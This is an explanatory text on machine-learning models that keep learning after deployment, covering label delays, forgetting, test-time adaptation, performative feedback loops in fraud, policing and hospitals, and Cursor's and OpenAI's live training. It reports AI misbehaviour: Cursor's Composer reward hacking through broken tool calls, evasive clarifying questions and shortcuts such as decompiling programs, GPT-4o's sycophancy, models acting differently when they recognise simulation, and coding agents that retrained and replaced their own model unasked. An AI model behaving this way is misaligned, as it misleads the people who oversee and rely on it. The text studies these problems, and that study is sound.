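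Late labels cause a different error. In the card system described earlier, the bank had blocked only 30% of affected cards a day after their first fraud. An operator might label a payment honest if nobody disputed it within a day. If individual frauds were detected at the same rate, about 70% of them would enter training as honest payments. Payments with a true fraud rate of 10% would appear to have a rate of 3%, and the model would learn to score them near 0.03 instead of 0.10. The operator can correct the labels later if the system kept the original inputs, but the model will have let fraudulent payments through in the meantime.

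Even prompt and correct labels describe past conditions. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) examines a plant that separates gases by making one of them stick to a solid under pressure. A neural network predicts how the plant will behave, and control software uses its predictions to choose the operating settings. If the operator waits for the plant to break a limit before retraining the network, the plant runs outside its specification while it generates the new training data. In the study, retraining therefore starts when an indicator crosses a threshold. This does not fully solve the problem if the disturbance keeps growing, because conditions have changed again by the time the plant applies the new settings.

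Many operators retrain at intervals instead. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. It retrains every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 attempted jobs, and its developers hold back the most recent day for testing. Because the window moves forward each day, the model never trains on old conditions, but a job from 31 days ago also has no influence on it. A fraud-scoring model with the same window would have no examples from the previous Christmas when December began.

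### Forgetting

A model can lose old knowledge even when nobody discards it on purpose. If the earlier scorer, with weight 2 and bias −3, updates on twenty legitimate payments in a row, all from new shops, its score for such payments falls from 0.27 to 0.04. The bias also falls to about −4.04, which cuts the score for familiar shops from 0.047 to 0.017. If 0.047 was right, the model now underestimates fraud at familiar shops by a factor of almost three. No payments from familiar shops arrived during this time, so nothing corrected the error.

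Researchers call this forgetting. A large neural network has far more weights than this scorer, but many of them still serve several purposes, so a change that improves performance on today's data can damage an ability that the data does not require.

Forgetting was the central problem in the Bosch maintenance study, because new product configurations kept entering production while machines went on making the old ones. A model that improved on the newest configuration but got worse on the others would have cost the company money on every older line. Feuerriegel compared continual learning with alternatives that included online learning, techniques for adapting a model to a new domain, a separate model for each configuration, and fine-tuning, which continues training on the new data.

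Continual learning saved more than 40% and outperformed methods that included fine-tuning and online learning, which is a strong argument for updating models carefully. It also outperformed the separate models, even though a model that serves only one configuration has no others to forget. The separate models may have done worse because each could learn only from its own machines.

A repair-time model shows what recent data alone can be worth. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) trained a neural network on vehicle repairs from 2013 to 2020, to predict which range of durations a repair would fall into. Further training on January to April 2021 raised its accuracy from 19.55% to 34.08% on repairs from the following four months. The study suggests that the model adapted to changes over time and began to recognise categories that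 it had previously missed. It was still wrong about two repairs in three. (The study calls this online learning, but it recommends updates every three or six months, which is closer to periodic retraining.)

The repair study used a very low learning rate, 0.0001, to preserve what the network had already learned, and the gas-separation study used a low rate for much the same reason. Another remedy is to mix some old examples into later training. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating the models that plan a self-driving car's path, tests this with 512 stored samples from each completed group of driving data. In two of its test sequences, the first group has 100,000 samples, so about one in two hundred is kept. Rehearsing the old samples increases the number of samples the model processes by 19% to 24% compared with training on new samples alone. A fraud team could do the same with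 last Christmas's payments, if it has permission to keep them.

### Updating without labels

The correct answers for live inputs, called labels, sometimes arrive too late to help or never arrive. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical device trained on patients from one demographic group and then used on patients from another. Test-time adaptation updates such a model from batches of new inputs without labels.

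Many neural networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, a measure of spread. In ordinary use, both figures come from the training data and stay fixed. One test-time adaptation technique recalculates them from live data.

Purchase amounts are a simple example, although normalisation layers usually work on numbers deeper inside the network. Suppose the average in training was 50 euros and the standard deviation was 20. A 90-euro purchase becomes (90 − 50) / 20 = 2, which the rest of the network treats as unusually large. If the supplier then switches to cents, the same purchase arrives as 9,000 and becomes 447.5, far outside anything in training. If the layer recalculates its statistics, the average becomes 5,000 and the standard deviation 2,000, so the purchase becomes 2 again and the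 model recovers, perhaps before anyone notices the fault.

However, the recalculation assumes that any difference between the new batch and the old data is irrelevant. Suppose the amounts stay in euros, but a gang starts making 90-euro purchases until they account for half of the batch, while the other half are for 50 euros. The average is now 70 and the standard deviation is still 20, so each of the gang's purchases becomes 1 instead of 2 and looks more ordinary because there are more of them. As with online learning, a customer's score also depends on other people's payments, in this case those in the same batch.

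Tent, a method from 2021 that many later methods built on, combined new normalisation statistics with entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a scorer with two possible answers and a score of p, it is:

**entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)**

The entropy of a two-class prediction is highest, at 0.69, when each class has probability 0.5, and it is zero when one class has probability 1. Tent uses entropy as the loss, so each update makes the model more certain. It adjusts only a scale and a shift after each normalisation layer.

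The weight and bias of the small scorer play similar roles, so the same example applies here. The scorer starts again with weight 2 and bias −3, and gives a payment at a new shop a score of 0.27. Without a label, one step of entropy minimisation at a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the weight and the bias by about 0.10 each, and the next identical payment scores 0.23. A reviewer's verdict of "honest" lowered the score to 0.22, so an update based only on the model's own prediction changed the score almost as much as one based on a reviewer's label.

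A related technique uses pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as correct answers. For a payment with a score of 0.27, "honest" is the more likely answer, so the pseudo-label is 0. The update is then the same as if a reviewer had labelled the payment honest.

This can work well when the shift is mild. If the model is right about most of the new data, making it more certain usually pushes the doubtful cases towards the correct side. However, the method cannot detect whether the model is right.

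Suppose all the payments at new shops are fraud. The first scores 0.27 and goes to review, but the second scores 0.23 and passes, as do all those after it. After ten updates, the score has fallen to 0.05 and the entropy has fallen from 0.58 to 0.20. Measured by entropy, the model has improved at every step, but it now misses all of these frauds. Online learning with a correct label after the first payment would have raised the score to 0.43.

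### Collapse

Minimising entropy too far can make a model useless. A classifier that gives every image the same label with total certainty has an entropy of zero, even though it is right for only one image in a thousand when a task has 1,000 equally common categories. A classifier that is certain of the correct answer every time also has an entropy of zero, so the loss is the same for both.

Schirmer and colleagues report that earlier research has documented persistent cases of this collapse, with accuracy close to zero. The danger increases under severe shifts and after long periods of adaptation. Errors can compound because each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed, and a model that has drifted towards one answer gives that answer more often and then learns from it.

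Collapse often goes unnoticed because the operator has no labels to calculate accuracy, and the model's confidence, the easiest figure to watch, is higher than ever. Schirmer and colleagues regard test-time adaptation as a temporary way to extend a model's life before someone must take it offline and retrain it. They pair it with a separate monitor to detect when retraining is needed.

Forgetting happens here too. A camera model that adapts to a week of fog may do worse when the sky clears. An operator can limit this by restoring the original weights at regular intervals, but then the model has to adapt again each time the fog returns.

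### Language models that train during use

Language models have an advantage in this kind of learning because ordinary text contains its own training signal. The model predicts the next word in a document, and its prediction is checked against the word that follows. Developers can therefore train it on a user's documents without labelling them, and store some of the information in its weights instead of its context. This training rewards accurate prediction of the text even when the text is false.

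A language model can learn an individual fact with very little training. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) taught a model 192 facts it had never seen. It took a median of about four updates for the model's probability score for the right answer to reach 0.9. Facts the model had learned earlier in the experiment took about 0.7 fewer updates to relearn, a saving of roughly 18%, so some trace of the earlier training must have survived in the weights. An operator who wants to erase a fact therefore cannot assume it is gone just because the model no longer produces it.

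Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments suggest that weight updates add little when an agent already has a good memory. Once their agent had past attempts in its context, updating its weights raised its success rate by only about two percentage points on average. This small gain helps explain why training during use is still mostly a research technique in 2026.

Software agents that maintain a system may also change its weights. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the AI security firm Irregular, describes experiments in which coding agents retrained and replaced their own underlying model without being instructed to.

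### Cursor's autocomplete model

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without a correct answer for each case. The model takes an action, the developer's software scores the result with a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. The developer still has to decide what to reward, and any mistakes in that decision affect what the model learns.

Cursor used this method for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab receives a request each time a user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

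Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept, then the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only when its chance of success is above 25%. The model needs no separate training to estimate that chance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

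The training algorithm needs on-policy data, which is data produced by the version of the model it is about to update. Once the weights change, earlier suggestions come from a different version, and calculations based on them become less reliable. Cursor therefore releases the new version to users and collects their reactions to it. When the company described this process, each round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

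The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was that programmers had fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so its users' reactions are harder to interpret than a press of the Tab key.

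Most of Composer's training happens in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce a computer fairly well, but Jackson and colleagues say the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. They therefore began using the five-hour cycle to train on real sessions as well. Software in the editor records how users respond, and other software turns those responses into rewards.

Short update cycles help the team keep its training data on-policy or nearly so, meaning that the data comes from the model being updated or a very similar version. Training on older data would be more likely to push some behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data gives a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch of sessions.

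Cursor compared versions in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for a response. These gains are useful for one stage of training, but the post gives no margins of error. The first two figures also resemble the user reactions that Cursor trains on, so they are better evidence that the method improves the measures it targets than that the code became better.

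Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast with Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, describes the limits of training on real user sessions. Users will not give feedback on a model that is too poor to use, so real sessions can improve a good model but cannot create one from scratch. In a simulation, the developer can also let a model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas a real user provides only one attempt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied part of the infrastructure, adds that a bad attempt in production spoils somebody's work, while one in a simulation wastes only computing time.

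### Broken tool calls and avoided edits

Composer twice learned to earn better rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or operate a terminal. Cursor's software originally discarded any session that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward.

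Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt has an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken call removes the session from training, which amounts to a reward of 0, so Composer has an incentive to make one. Training never rewards the broken call directly, but it makes failed attempts less likely, which makes the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures, which would give them a reward of −1 in this example. The post does not explain how the team discovered the problem.

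In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could be penalised for bad code but not for code it never wrote. Some questions are welcome when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. According to Cursor, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. The team noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

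Tab also receives zero reward for doing nothing. This works as intended because a programmer who is typing has not asked for a suggestion and loses little if none appears. The same zero encourages evasion in Composer, where users have asked for something specific, such as a bug fix, and want it done.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live data gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because every part of the system that collects data and calculates rewards may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts that score. Real users want to get something done and will be dissatisfied if it doesn't happen, so each attempt at cheating in effect becomes a bug report.

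Cassano says in the podcast that models sometimes recognise that they are in a simulated environment and behave differently there, using tricks that raise their reward. Live training doesn't reward tricks that work only on a simulated computer. It also means developers don't have to guess what users are like.

But Cursor's two examples provide little support for the argument. Users probably noticed that broken tool calls had left their tasks undone, but their dissatisfaction had no effect on the training because Cursor's software was discarding those sessions. The post says that monitoring revealed the avoided edits, and does not mention complaints. A polite question may slightly annoy a programmer without prompting anyone to report a fault. If a user does report one, the experiment has already disrupted that person's work.

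The comparison is also unfair to simulations. Two months later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described cheating that the company caught in simulated training. In some exercises, another agent had deleted a feature from a program, and Composer had to write it again. In one case, Composer used a leftover cache file to reconstruct part of what was missing. In another, it decompiled a program to recover the details of an interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools, without involving any users. In both simulated and live training, developers can check how the model gets its results as well as how it scores.

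Jackson and colleagues themselves note that the reward must truly capture what users want. If it does, raising the reward improves the product by definition. In both of their cases it did not, which is why cheating raised the reward. Even a reward that matched users' reactions perfectly would leave a problem, because people sometimes react well to things that are bad for them.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

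OpenAI ran into this problem a year before Cursor published its argument. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

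OpenAI trained GPT-4o with reinforcement learning that combined rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This feedback can be useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

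OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though most of their concern was about tone and style. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

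The A/B test with real users did not expose the fault, and their approval was part of the reason OpenAI released the model. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but someone who has just read a warm endorsement of a bad decision has no comparable check, at least in the minutes before clicking a feedback button. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would bring the reward closer to what people want, but the signal would arrive later, as fraud labels do.

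The wider release revealed the problem within days. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Cursor's argument is stronger here, although finding the problem required millions of people to use the faulty version and OpenAI's staff to interpret their reactions correctly. Late on Sunday night the company changed the instructions in the model's context, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours to do without causing new faults.

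The rollback was relatively simple because the update was a discrete release. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it knew which version had introduced the problem and which one to restore. A five-hour cycle would allow 19 releases between the Thursday when the rollout began and the Monday when OpenAI withdrew it, and each release would make the previous one's test results out of date. Suppose each version agreed with users 1% more often than the one before, and the developer's tests allowed changes of up to 2%. All 19 versions would pass, but the last would agree with users about 21% more often than the model they started with, and the developer would have no single bad update to withdraw.

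## Feedback loops between a model and its environment

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on people's ratings of its answers, so the model had helped to produce its own training data.

A feedback loop can form even if a model's weights don't change. Suppose a route planner with frozen weights sends thousands of drivers down a side street because the live traffic feed shows that it is empty. Ten minutes later, the feed shows the jam those drivers have caused, and the planner sends the next drivers somewhere else. If the developer also retrains the planner on that day's journeys, its advice affects its weights as well as its input.

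In this example the output changes what happens on the road, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls an outcome feedback loop. An output can also change what gets recorded, as when a bank blocks a payment and never gets a label for it.

### Retraining a model that changes what it predicts

Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that the data would be the same whichever model the developer released. The theory of performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out in *Performative Prediction* (2020), drops this assumption. Let θ stand for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with those weights. The performative risk is then

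**PR(θ) = E[loss(data, θ)], with data drawn from D(θ)**

A change in θ changes both the predictions and the data. Developers usually respond by retraining. They collect data from D(θₜ), find the weights with the lowest average loss on that data, release them as θₜ₊₁, and repeat the process. If retraining returns the weights already in use, the model has reached a stable point.

For example, a supermarket gives an item more shelf space when it forecasts higher sales. The simplest possible model has a single weight, θ, and forecasts that number of crates every week. Average sales are 10 + eθ, where e measures how strongly the forecast affects sales. With squared error as the loss, the best forecast for last round's data is its average, so

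**next θ = 10 + e × current θ**

| Round | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 | e = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | 0 |
| Long run | approaches 20 | grows without limit | alternates |

When e is 0.5, the distance to 20 halves every round. At 20 the forecast is exactly right, although half of the sales happen only because of the forecast. When e is 1.2, each extra crate in the forecast adds more than one crate to sales, and retraining never catches up. (A real supermarket would run out of shelves or customers, and the formula would stop applying.)

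When e is negative, a higher prediction lowers the actual outcome. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a navigation system that predicts congestion, so drivers take other routes and the congestion disappears. If each minute of predicted delay shortens the actual delay by a minute, e is −1. The system predicts no delay and the actual delay is ten minutes, so it next predicts ten minutes and there is no delay, and this cycle repeats indefinitely.

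### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- A small change in the weights causes only a small change in the data. The number ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the weights.
- The loss is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point and sides that curve upwards at least at a rate γ. Mathematicians call this strong convexity.
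- The slope of the loss does not change abruptly when the weights or the data change. The number β limits how fast it can change.

Retraining then converges if ε < γ/β, because each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the supermarket's squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if e lies between −1 and 1.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases. Most neural networks fail the second condition because their loss has many local minima instead of a single minimum. Retraining them may still settle, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

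Convergence can be slow even when it is guaranteed. Starting from 0, the supermarket takes 7 rounds to get within 1% of its stable point if e is 0.5, and 44 if e is 0.9. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that pace, 44 rounds could take more than a year.

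*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the traffic example, refitting on the last two rounds together gives 0, 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25, 5.6 and so on, approaching 5 instead of swinging endlessly between 0 and 10. In the supermarket example with an e of 1.2, the forecasts would still grow without limit, but more slowly.

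The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the developer releases it. This assumption fits fraud poorly, because a gang may need months to find a model's weak spot and will remember it afterwards.

### Stable models that do harm

A stable model fits the data it produces, but another model might have a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues mention a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that for one group of borrowers the chance of default is 0.45 + 0.3s, where s is the model's prediction of that chance. The stable prediction is 0.643, because 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.643 = 0.643. Its average squared error is 0.230.

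If the model predicts 0.75 instead, 67.5% of the borrowers default. The prediction is too high, but the average squared error falls to 0.225 because outcomes become easier to predict as more borrowers default. The model with the lowest performative risk therefore overstates the probability of default and causes more borrowers to default. Minimising performative risk is sensible only if the loss function includes the harm to borrowers, and squared error doesn't include it.

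When the loop is weak, stable models are close to the models with the lowest performative risk, provided the loss is strongly convex and does not change too sharply when the data change. When the loop is stronger, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

### Blocked payments and missing labels

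Suppose a bank blocks every payment that its fraud model scores at 75 or more, and the model wrongly scores payments with a new kind of prepaid card at 90. Customers attempt 1,000 such payments a month, of which 30 are fraudulent, and the bank blocks them all, including the 970 honest ones. Blocked payments get no labels, so retraining the model doesn't correct the score.

If the scorer had instead scored these payments too low, at 10, the 30 frauds would have gone through. Cardholders would have disputed most of them within weeks, and retraining would have raised the score. Retraining can therefore correct a fraud scorer that is too lenient with some kind of payment, but not one that is too strict. These mistakes could accumulate over many rounds of retraining, because any kind of payment that the model scores too high permanently drops out of the data. Cursor's coding agent exploited a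 similar gap when its broken tool calls removed likely failures from its training data.

This is called the problem of selective labels. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from the travel company Booking.com, stresses that a company can't simply label its blocked payments "fraud", because it only suspects that they are fraudulent. Doing so would train the model to reproduce its own past decisions.

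Many companies deal with this by approving a small random share of payments regardless of their score. Suppose the bank would normally block 20,000 payments a month and lets 1% of them through. If 140 of these 200 payments turn out to be fraud and each is worth 100 euros, the bank loses 14,000 euros but learns that about 30% of its blocks are mistakes, give or take six percentage points. About ten of the 200 would be prepaid-card payments, nearly all of them legitimate, which is enough to expose the error. Tax and colleagues also discuss cheaper ways to choose which payments to let through, such as favouring those with a low expected cost or the most uncertain predictions.

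According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), insurers commonly investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and never those with the lowest. Investigation may be the only way an insurer finds out that a claim is fraudulent, so a new type of fraud to which the model gives a low score can continue unnoticed.

Random checks do not remove the delay in labels. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no procedure can guarantee the current error rate of automatic decisions from past data alone. The same past data can be consistent with today's automatic approvals being all correct or all wrong, so the bank has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change. In Deng's simulations on public fraud data, too few checks meant a long wait for enough evidence to automate a decision, while too many took up the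 reviewers' time.

### Police patrols and recorded crime

Selective labels can also make a model send people back to the same place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol. Officers can discover and record crimes only where the software has sent them.

The study represents this with an urn of red and black balls, where each colour stands for one of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and an officer patrols the matching area. The ball then goes back into the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too, which makes future patrols of that area more likely.

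If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols eventually settles at a random level that depends on the balls at the start and on early luck, and the software does not correct it to reflect the equal crime rates. If an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the share of patrols going to the second area approaches 100%.

This last result describes the long-run limit, which the system can take an extremely long time to approach. If each area starts with 100 balls, a rough calculation shows that the area with less crime would still receive about 30% of patrols after 1.4 million recorded crimes. Patrols concentrate faster when the gap in crime rates is wider, or when the software discards old records, which gives new ones more weight. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues removed each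 ball with a probability of 1% per round. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the area with more crime, but within 1,000 days the simulation was sending practically all of them there.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not police are nearby. If reports and discoveries count equally, the study's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%.

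The proposed correction is to discard some records of discovered crimes, and a larger share of them where police go more often. Suppose officers spend 900 days in one area and 100 in another, and discover a crime on 10% of days in both. They record 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. Keeping 10% of the records from the first area and 90% from the second leaves nine from each, which correctly reflects the equal crime rates. A police force could filter its records this way without changing the software. When Ensign and colleagues did so in simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio instead of drifting away from it.

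However, the correction assumes that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to the true crime rate. If people in one area rarely call the police, or officers there record offences they would ignore elsewhere, the filtered data will still be wrong.

### Medical warnings that prevent the predicted harm

In hospitals, a feedback loop can make a good model look bad. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. When doctors prevent this with fluids and hydrocortisone, the warning looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

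Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. It misses another 20 patients who would also develop it. Its precision is 60%, and it catches 60 of 80 cases, or 75%. Doctors then treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 60 cases. Only 30 of the 100 flagged patients develop low blood pressure, so precision appears to be 30%. The model also appears to catch only 30 of 50 cases, or 60%. Its predictions are as good as before, but both measures fall further as the treatment becomes more effective.

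*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of cases caught differed from its true value by about 40%, and observed precision differed by about 65%, although the model had not changed.

Retraining on these records can harm patients. The new model would learn that patients like the 100 have a 30% risk, and if doctors treat only patients above 50%, they would stop treating this group. All 60 cases would then occur, and the next retraining would raise the predicted risk again. The hospital would alternate between treating these patients and leaving them untreated, a cycle like the one in the traffic example. Training only on untreated patients doesn't solve this, because the patients doctors leave untreated are mostly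 low-risk.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, in 6,877 patients at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours. The fast responses were not randomly assigned, so other differences between patients may explain part of this gap. But if the alerts did save lives, some correct predictions will look like mistakes in the hospitals' data because the patients survived.

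The opposite loop makes a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on old records predicts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. The hospital doesn't offer them ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO has since improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't learn that from its records.

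Accuracy after release therefore can't show whether such a model helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can keep ranking patients well while its use harms them, and that worse ranking may even be a sign of benefit. A better test is to introduce the model in randomly chosen wards or hospitals and compare patient outcomes there with those in the rest. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that an early-warning system called CONCERN reduced mortality by 35.6% in one such trial.

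### Sleep reminders on a video platform

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence from a recommender system in use. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly raised the ranking of the reminders until one appeared in their feed. This changed at most one recommendation per user, and a typical user receives about 400 a day.

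The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. The reminders reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. The platform stopped boosting the videos after the campaign, but night-time use stayed between 3.6% and 6.9% higher for the next eight weeks. Overall use remained about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared.

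Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. The reminders produced new data about their tastes, and the system then adjusted what it showed them. The treatment group's feeds shifted towards the kinds of video that celebrity fans tended to receive before the experiment, which supports this explanation. Live-stream viewing, which the video recommender doesn't control, did not change.

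Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased late-night use. The evidence that the recommender's learning caused the increase is weaker, since the researchers observed the feeds but not the model's weights. In the weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in the feeds rose by only 0.6% in relative terms, while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%, from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. People who stay up later may just watch more gaming videos. Luo and colleagues also accept that the campaign's videos might have strengthened users' general attachment to the platform. To separate these explanations, the platform could have excluded the reactions of half the treatment group from the recommender's training data.

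### Whether most loops are weak

The theory may make feedback loops sound more dangerous than they are. If e is 0.05 in the supermarket example, the forecast settles at 10.5 instead of 10, and the loop hardly matters. Many loops also correct themselves, as when cardholders dispute the frauds that a lenient scorer lets through. Even on the video platform, the effect on night-time use shrank over time.

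The evidence on policing partly supports this objection. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised field trial in which either human analysts or an algorithm chose the areas to patrol each day. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. But the trial did not test where patrols would concentrate after long use of the algorithm, which is what the urn model describes.

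In Semsar and colleagues' own simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, conventional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, produced loops similar to those of predictive policing, using much simpler statistics. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, whereas an earlier study of Oakland had found that they went to minority ones. A city therefore can't assume that the software will have the same effects as it did elsewhere, or that replacing it with hot-spot policing will remove the loop.

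A loop also doesn't have to be strong to do harm. In the sepsis example, the hospital's loop makes each prediction less likely to come true, yet retraining still leads the hospital to withdraw a treatment that works. The bank's loop corrects errors on approved payments but not on blocked ones, so the same system can support both sides of the argument.

Weak loops are also hard to detect. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes giving different predictions to different groups and testing whether their outcomes differ, but finds that some effects remain undetectable with the number of cases available. For instance, if a higher risk score raised borrowers' default rate from 10% to 11%, a lender would need about 15,000 borrowers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A lender with a million customers could run that test, but it would have to give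 some of them scores it believed to be wrong. An intensive care unit with a few hundred patients a year would have too small a sample, and few doctors would agree to show false predictions for patients who might die.

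## Deliberate manipulation of live data

Thieves who make purchases to change how a fraud model treats later ones are manipulating the model, whereas those who switch from gift cards to train tickets are avoiding it. Manipulation doesn't require breaking into the bank or seeing its training set, because the bank accepts payments from anyone with a card and may later train the model on those payments. Similarly, anyone can email a company whose AI assistant reads its mail, or put up a sign where a car's camera will see it.

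The damage depends on what the input changes. A disguised payment changes one decision. A false document in a language model's stored context can affect every answer the software retrieves it for, until someone deletes it. Inputs that alter shared weights can affect every customer, and the effect remains after the inputs are deleted.

### False readings and altered scenes

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 smartphones along an almost empty street in Berlin. Google Maps treated each phone as a separate car and showed a traffic jam. Each phone was reporting its real position and speed, so a check of individual readings would have found nothing wrong.

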